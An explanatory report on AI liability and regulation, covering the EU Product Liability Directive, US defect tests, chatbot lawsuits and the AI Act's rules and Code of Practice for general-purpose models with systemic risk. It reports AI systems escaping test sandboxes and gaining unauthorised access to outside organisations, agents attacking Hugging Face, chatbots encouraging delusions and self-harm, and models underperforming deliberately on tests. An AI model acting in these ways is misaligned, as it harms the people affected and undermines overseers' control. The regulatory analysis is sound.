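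Copies of a program are identical, so one copy can't be defective in the way that one bottle in a batch can. If a cooking app's instructions for preserving vegetables killed 1 user in 500,000, the company could argue that this is a low error rate for any source of recipes. A victim's family could reply that nobody expects a recipe to be fatal. A court would have to decide whether people are entitled to an app that never makes this mistake or only to one that rarely does.

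In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued that liability should be the main way of regulating AI. They said product safety methods force lawmakers to work backwards from an enormous range of possible harms. A company that expects to be held liable for a breach has a reason to know what data it used and how to retrain its system. But this incentive is weak if victims cannot prove their case or the company cannot pay.

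### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's main law on defective products dates from 1985. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

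Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product. Recital 13 confirms that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a user's device or in the cloud, and that an AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer. The Directive does not apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

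A chatbot already on sale stays under the old directive at first, but a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning counts as a new release under recital 40. Companies often replace the models behind their chatbots, so many popular chatbots will probably come under the new rules fairly soon.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no known public progress, including Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

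If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for.

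Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth date to use a companion app is behaving predictably. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes would not make it safe if it recommends a lethal dose.

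The court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and a company that hosts its own chatbot can always do so.

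Complying with safety law is not a defence unless the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A medical device can therefore have a valid CE marking and still be defective.

Another defence may be more useful to AI companies. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Developers often cannot explain why a model fails, but the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A company that sees its chatbot encouraging delusions has discovered the problem, even if it cannot find the cause inside the model. The defence fits better where a behaviour first appears after release and no known test would have revealed it, though recital 32 counts against the company even then. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic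 engineering products.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use for work. It excludes property used only for work. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. If an AI agent loses its user's savings in a bad trade, the user needs another legal basis for a claim, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool also needs another legal basis.

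The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on a company's fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

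Chatbot companies may also rely on recital 13, under which information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Comparing a chatbot's answers to that advice is weak, because the newspaper only carried what a person had written, while a chatbot produces its advice by running. Recital 13 also recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

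### Proving the defect and its effect

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This is hard when they have only a chat history and the company has the test results. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in an understandable form.

Article 10 also lets the court presume a defect in three situations:

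- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The second situation connects liability to the AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider whose system lacks the required logs may face a presumption that the system was defective.

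If a defect is established and typically causes the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the causal link. In technically complex cases where proof would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. Under Recital 48, which gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, victims are not expected to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

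Victims may be unable to prove even that a product likely caused their harm. The companion chatbot described earlier adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a hospital stay. If 1 in 10,000 users would have ended up in hospital anyway, then 1,500 of 10 million users go to hospital, 500 of them because of the chatbot. On these figures alone, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular stay is one in three, so all 1,500 claims could fail. A victim would need more specific evidence, such as a transcript in which the chatbot encourages the victim's delusion shortly before the crisis.

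### The American tests for a defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and there are two main tests for a defective design.

The consumer expectations test developed from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law. A product fails the test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury can apply the test without engineering evidence if the danger is within everyday experience. The test is harder to apply to a new technology such as a chatbot, because users may have no clear idea of how safe it should be.

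The risk–utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) normally requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Suppose a chatbot company could add a feature that detects conversations about suicide and directs users to human help. The feature would cost $3 million a year, including the cost of false alarms, and would prevent one death every two years on average. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the feature prevents $5 million of harm a year, so leaving it out suggests a defect, though juries rarely do the calculation this explicitly.

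In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed victims to use either test. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), partly because it did not want to make victims prove an alternative design.

Both tests cover foreseeable misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that a carmaker need not design for collisions because cars are not meant to crash. Victims can also sue if the manufacturer failed to warn adequately of a risk in foreseeable use that it knew or should have known about. Obvious dangers usually need no warning. As under the EU Directive, a warning does not necessarily excuse a dangerous design, especially if a safer one was practical.

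### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on chatbots as products concerns Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the app's design had caused his death.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida allowed most of the case to continue, including the product liability claims. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The claims could proceed even though they involved harmful conversations, because Garcia alleged that design defects had made those conversations possible.

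This distinction goes back at least to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. The distinction is workable for a missing age check, which is clearly a matter of an app's design. It is much harder to apply to a model trained to agree with its users, because the agreeable words are both expression and a result of the design.

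Character Technologies also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. At that stage, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. FIRE, a free speech organisation, criticises the court's analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway did dismiss a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Futurism reported.

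On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether they would justify a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury examined the evidence. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places the Garcia ruling alongside rulings on social media addiction, in which companies argued that their platforms were services. The judges in those cases looked at how particular features worked, such as parental controls, instead of classifying a whole platform. This approach suits chatbots better than a single answer for everything a chatbot does. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like Garcia's may give false hope, or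 that such suits may eventually overwhelm the AI industry.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Several American states have sued chatbot companies on different legal grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character Technologies as the first. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Its claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

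The eight suits of 14 October 2026 rest on consumer protection law instead. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI points to its protections for young users, such as parental controls. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

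A state that sues a company for deception can focus on the gap between what the company told consumers and what it knew, without having to meet the tests for a design defect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same strategy won $942 million from Meta. But a company might respond to such a claim by advertising more honestly, without making its product safer, so the states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. Some want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would work more like safety regulation than compensation.

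On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026) article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. As alleged, the case concerns how OpenAI conducted its own work rather than a defect in something it sold, so it is closer to negligence than to product liability.

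### When the victim is a stranger and the attacker a criminal

The victim does not have to be the product's buyer or user. The EU Directive protects any natural person injured by a defective product, and American courts generally let bystanders sue too. Companies cannot claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If a hacker uses a security flaw to make a household robot injure someone, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation. But the victim must first show that the product was defective. The public may well be entitled to expect that a chatbot will not help plan a murder, but it is less clear that a chatbot is defective because it answered an innocent-looking question and the answer later helped a murderer.

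When someone uses a product to commit a crime, American courts mainly ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the product or the company's conduct unreasonable. Litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is now testing this rule. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The company replies that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The attacker's messages will matter a great deal, because a stated intention to kill is much stronger evidence of foreseeability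 than a general question about guns.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, rather than leaving the question of liability to the courts.

### Losses that no company could pay

The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new Directive forbids such caps. But a company still cannot pay more than it has, and like a cap, this limit weakens its incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

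Suppose a company with €20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs €2 trillion. The expected loss to society is €2 billion a year. The company can lose at most its €20 billion, so its own expected loss is only €20 million a year. A safeguard that costs €100 million a year and halves the risk would cut society's expected loss by €1 billion a year but the company's by only €10 million, so a company that thought only about liability would not buy it.

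Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, and insurers might demand better safeguards. But no insurer could cover €2 trillion, and the Directive does not require insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, Article 8(5) allows member states to use compensation schemes for victims, preferably without public money. AI has no arrangement comparable to the one for nuclear accidents, which the Directive leaves to international conventions where those apply. These conventions generally make the plant operator liable without fault, cap its liability and require it to have financial cover, and some add public funds.

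People also cannot easily sue before a catastrophe happens. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt such suits would succeed. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that if a smaller accident shows a company was also risking a catastrophe too large to compensate, the court could add punitive damages for that risk. The company would then pay for the danger while it still had money. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Courts could not award such damages under the EU Directive, which provides only for compensation.

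## The separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

Chapter V of the AI Act, on general-purpose models, starts from a model's capabilities rather than its purpose, which is where a lawyer would start when judging whether a lift or a hiring program is safe. The chapter's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice are meant to be the most capable ones.

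### How ChatGPT changed the law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems into risk categories by their use. Lawmakers were still discussing it when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a model without a fixed purpose is hard to place in any of the proposal's categories.

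Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first version to take full account of such models. Parliament called them "foundation models" and wanted developers to test them early, so that a flaw such as language bias would not pass into every product built on them. The models were among the most controversial subjects in the negotiations with national governments, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final text drops the term "foundation model" and refers only to general-purpose AI.

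The compromise sets two levels of duties. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Most must also write technical documentation and inform the companies that build on their models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also manage that risk.

### Which models have systemic risk

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the threshold rises whenever someone builds a more advanced model.

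Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and supply the results to others. For example, if a model can find unknown security flaws and thousands of companies have built it into their coding tools, an attacker could use that ability through any of those tools.

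Unlike the Safety Gate grid, Chapter V makes the scale of the harm part of the definition.

The word "specific" may exclude a risk from the definition even when the danger hasn't changed. Suppose a model released in 2025 could help a novice through one step in making a pathogen, and two years later newer models are far more advanced. The old model is as dangerous as before, but the risk may no longer meet the definition because the model's capabilities no longer match the most advanced ones. By comparison, a lift with weak brakes is still dangerous when newer lifts are better. The rule's defenders can reply that the newest models add most to the danger, and that the rule limits a heavy burden to a few large companies.

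Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers estimate this figure for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. Its provider must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the number of users and the types of input.

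Training computation is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. In their 2025 statement, which appears with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computation, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

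### A protein model at the edge of the definition

The threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only through a service with safety filters, but anyone can download the smallest.

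In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They did not base these ratings on laboratory tests, and they acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. They want the Act to cover ESM3 but conclude that it currently does not.

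ESM3 may not count as a general-purpose model, and only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the legal sense. Article 3(63) requires such a model to show "significant generality" and perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. ESM3 can predict structures, design new proteins and label their functions, but it is open to argument whether these are distinct tasks or variations on one task. Recital 98 supports covering ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters.

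The Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, because it generates proteins and their rough test requires a model to generate language, images or video. The guidelines also list a model for "physical systems" as an example of one that is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues reply that Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that can count towards systemic risk. This is good evidence that lawmakers had biology in mind, but weaker evidence that they meant to cover models that handle only these sequences, since a general chatbot can also read a genetic sequence.

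Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3, and preferably to revise its guidelines too. But dropping the language test might not be enough to cover the downloadable version. They say training that version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but the usual estimate for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens is about 6.5 × 10^21, a fifteenth of the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version, which the developer controls least, is also the furthest from meeting the definition.

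Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models, whether or not they are general-purpose, would solve this more cleanly but would take years. Until then, neither of the Act's two regimes covers ESM3. It is not on the list of high-risk uses, and it is not part of a regulated product such as a lift or a toy.

### The duties in Article 55

A provider whose model has systemic risk must do four things:

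- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

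These duties leave at least as much open as the rules for high-risk systems. Article 55 does not specify which risks to test for or how much risk may remain. Providers can rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### Who wrote the Code and who has signed it

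Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On 1 August 2025, the Commission confirmed the Code as a way of complying with the Act.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are smaller companies whose models may never reach the threshold for systemic risk. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). No Chinese developer is on the list.

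Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable, because the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow it. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under Article 55 but must explain its own method of meeting them.

### From risk to release under the Code

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The signatory must finish the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and must send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

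For each model, the company then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- The model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to such an accident.
- People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model enables manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

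The company must also look for other risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The company writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, much as an authority does under the Safety Gate method.

The company then analyses the risk by collecting information from sources such as past incidents and expert interviews, testing the model, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number or a word like "moderate". Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, using at least the skills and tools a realistic attacker would have. Unlike lift inspectors, they must also guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately performs badly.

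The company compares the results with acceptance criteria in its Framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria are tiers defined by measurable levels of capability, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The comparison must include a safety margin. For example, a company might set its critical cyber tier at breaking into 10% of a set of well-defended test networks, with a margin of 3 percentage points. The model breaks into 6% of the networks when the company tests it and 9% when outside testers use better tools. The 9% result is within the margin, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier and apply the safeguards planned for it.

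If a risk is not acceptable, the provider may not go ahead. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On this point the Code is stricter than Article 9's rules for high-risk systems, because it does not exclude risks that the provider does not know how to reduce.

Companies still choose their own tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but considers it critical that they decide in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A company could still get around this by revising its Framework, but it must record the reason in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, so the regulator would at least be able to see the change.

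The company also reports to the AI Office on each model by the time it goes on the market, though the Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends a shorter interim report. The model report must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office doesn't see only results the company has chosen. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

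Incident reports have fixed deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

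A death has a longer deadline than a hack, presumably because a hack can spread to other victims within hours.

The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. One way to comply is to give an executive the job of monitoring risk and keep that person out of research and product development. In October 2026 the Commission published a study of these provisions, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a checklist for providers.

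### "Safety" and "security" in the Code

The Code's glossary defines "deception" and "near miss" but not "safety", so the word's meaning has to come from its use. Safety mitigations limit the harm a model does or helps others do. For example, the company may remove dangerous material from the training data, teach the model to refuse some requests, or give access only to vetted users. Security mitigations protect the model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They must be able to stop attackers including a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

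The two overlap when the threat comes from the model itself. The Code counts AI models, along with disgruntled employees, as possible insider threats. It requires companies to run models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep the models from copying themselves elsewhere.

The Code also uses "safe" comparatively. A company may do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means roughly that the new model is no more capable on the relevant tests and creates no new scenario for harm. A reference model will normally have gone through the full assessment. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published can qualify without that assessment, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

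### A comparison with the product safety template

| | Product safety template | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessment starts from | Intended purpose | Capabilities |
| Source of technical detail | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice, until there are harmonised standards |
| Independent assessment | Notified body, for some products | Outside evaluators, under the Code |
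| Sign of conformity | Declaration and CE marking | None |
| Supervisor | Mostly national authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Recall | Market surveillance authorities can order it | The Commission can require it |

Because these rules start from a model's capabilities, a company can't avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, which don't affect whether the model reaches 10^25 operations. The assessment still has to take use into account, including the tools and software that others may foreseeably connect to the model, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a bank's network.

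The Code partly serves as a standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still question a provider that follows it. A company that breaks a promise in the Code has not automatically broken the law either, since the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself.

Article 55 does not require independent assessment, but the Code normally does, so a signatory's model faces more outside testing than a hiring program. However, the company picks its own evaluators, whereas a member state designates notified bodies. The evaluators must be well qualified and financially independent of the company. If the company searches early and finds nobody suitable, it can go ahead without them, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty. A notified body can also keep a lift off the market by refusing a certificate, while an evaluator can only report what it found.

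General-purpose models with systemic risk have no CE marking or declaration of conformity, so a buyer cannot tell from a label whether anyone has checked the model. The AI Office receives the model report but does not approve it, so a provider can release a frontier model without government permission, just as a manufacturer can sell a lift without it. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

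Having one supervisor for the whole EU makes sense for a handful of companies whose models reach every member state, but it also concentrates the work in one body. In 2025 the drafting chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and pay technical experts far more than usual.

The Office's powers resemble those of a market surveillance authority. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

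These rules keep much of the older approach to product safety. The Code uses the Act's general definition of risk and adopts the precautionary principle. Providers are responsible for reasonably foreseeable harm and must judge both each risk and the overall risk acceptable, as under Article 9(5). They must also keep monitoring the model after its release. The Code goes beyond the older approach in one respect, because a company that finds a risk unacceptable may have to stop developing or using a model that it has not yet sold to anyone.

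### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

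By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

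Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the Office was asking providers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

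In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the incidents, because a company that cannot follow what its model is doing will struggle to meet any of the duties in Article 55.

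In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But the Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Any case would have to overcome the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers that. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could also point out that the companies signed the Code, which calls for sandboxes. But an escape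 does not prove a breach, because the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and a company could have taken reasonable precautions and still lost control of a test.

Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter, and two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. They want the information requests to lead, where necessary, to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to independently check providers' claims about computation and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. At present, a provider that understates its training computation might escape the systemic risk rules, and the AI Office would need its own evidence to notice.

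## Whether the product safety meaning can cover frontier model risks

A product is legally safe when its risk in foreseeable use is low enough to accept and its maker can show this. Scholars dispute whether a frontier model can ever be safe in that sense. The argument that it cannot has four premises:

- Product safety law judges a product in relation to a use, and a frontier model has no bounded use.
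- The maker must list hazards and estimate risks in advance, but some capabilities appear only after training or release.
- Authorities assess one product at a time, whereas some harms arise from many systems acting together.
- Withdrawals and recalls assume that someone can still stop the harm.

Even if all four premises are true, the legal meaning may still apply. The premises about many systems and about recalls concern procedures that lawmakers can change without redefining "safe". The premises about use and foresight are more serious, because applying the definition requires judging a use and estimating a risk.

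### A product with no bounded use

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares AI models with geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for a road and another if it is for a dam. The developer of a language model cannot choose a standard by use, because the same model will answer emails and draft contracts. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis, adds that the AI Act's high-risk duties are written for systems whose purpose is decided before they are built. For example, training data must suit the people on whom the system will be used, but the developer of a general model may learn who they are only after training, if at all.

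Product safety law has long covered things with many uses, such as rope and kitchen knives. The General Product Safety Regulation refers to reasonably foreseeable conditions of use and does not require a product to have a single purpose. Under the standard ISO 26262, car suppliers can analyse a part whose final use they do not know as a "safety element out of context", based on stated assumptions about the car.

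The safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli report in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that this method is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive each wheel separately, only the rear axle, or some combination. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A model that people in 50 occupations use with 20 sets of tools already has 1,000 combinations to analyse.

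An assessor can avoid much of this work by starting from the harm. Few of the 1,000 combinations could lead to an attack that kills thousands, and the assessor can ask what the model would have to contribute to such an attack. The lack of a bounded use is therefore a serious obstacle to calling a model safe for everyday work, where each task has its own errors and acceptable error rate, but a smaller one to assessing the few extreme harms that worry safety researchers most.

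### Capabilities that nobody listed

Developers regularly discover abilities that they did not train for. Boine and Rolnick give the example of GPT-4, which could play chess, though badly, and had probably learned it from descriptions of games in its training data. They point out that nobody can test every input in every context, and that an update can make a test result out of date the next day. Helberger and Diakopoulos wrote in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), during the chatbot's first months, that it was impossible to predict which risks such models would bring.

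The best reply is that the law requires foresight of kinds of harm, and engineers can foresee these without knowing exactly how a system will fail. In a hazard and operability study, they consider what would happen if each function were missing, mistimed, excessive or replaced by something else. For an agent that pays invoices, they would consider a missed payment, an unrequested one, a payment of ten times the right amount and a payment to the wrong company. McDermid and colleagues think researchers could adapt the method to general-purpose models, though this work has barely begun.

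AI companies have also named dangerous capabilities in advance. Google DeepMind's first safety framework listed capability levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and the company planned tests to detect when a model was approaching them. A company that has published such a list can hardly argue later that harm from those capabilities was unforeseeable.

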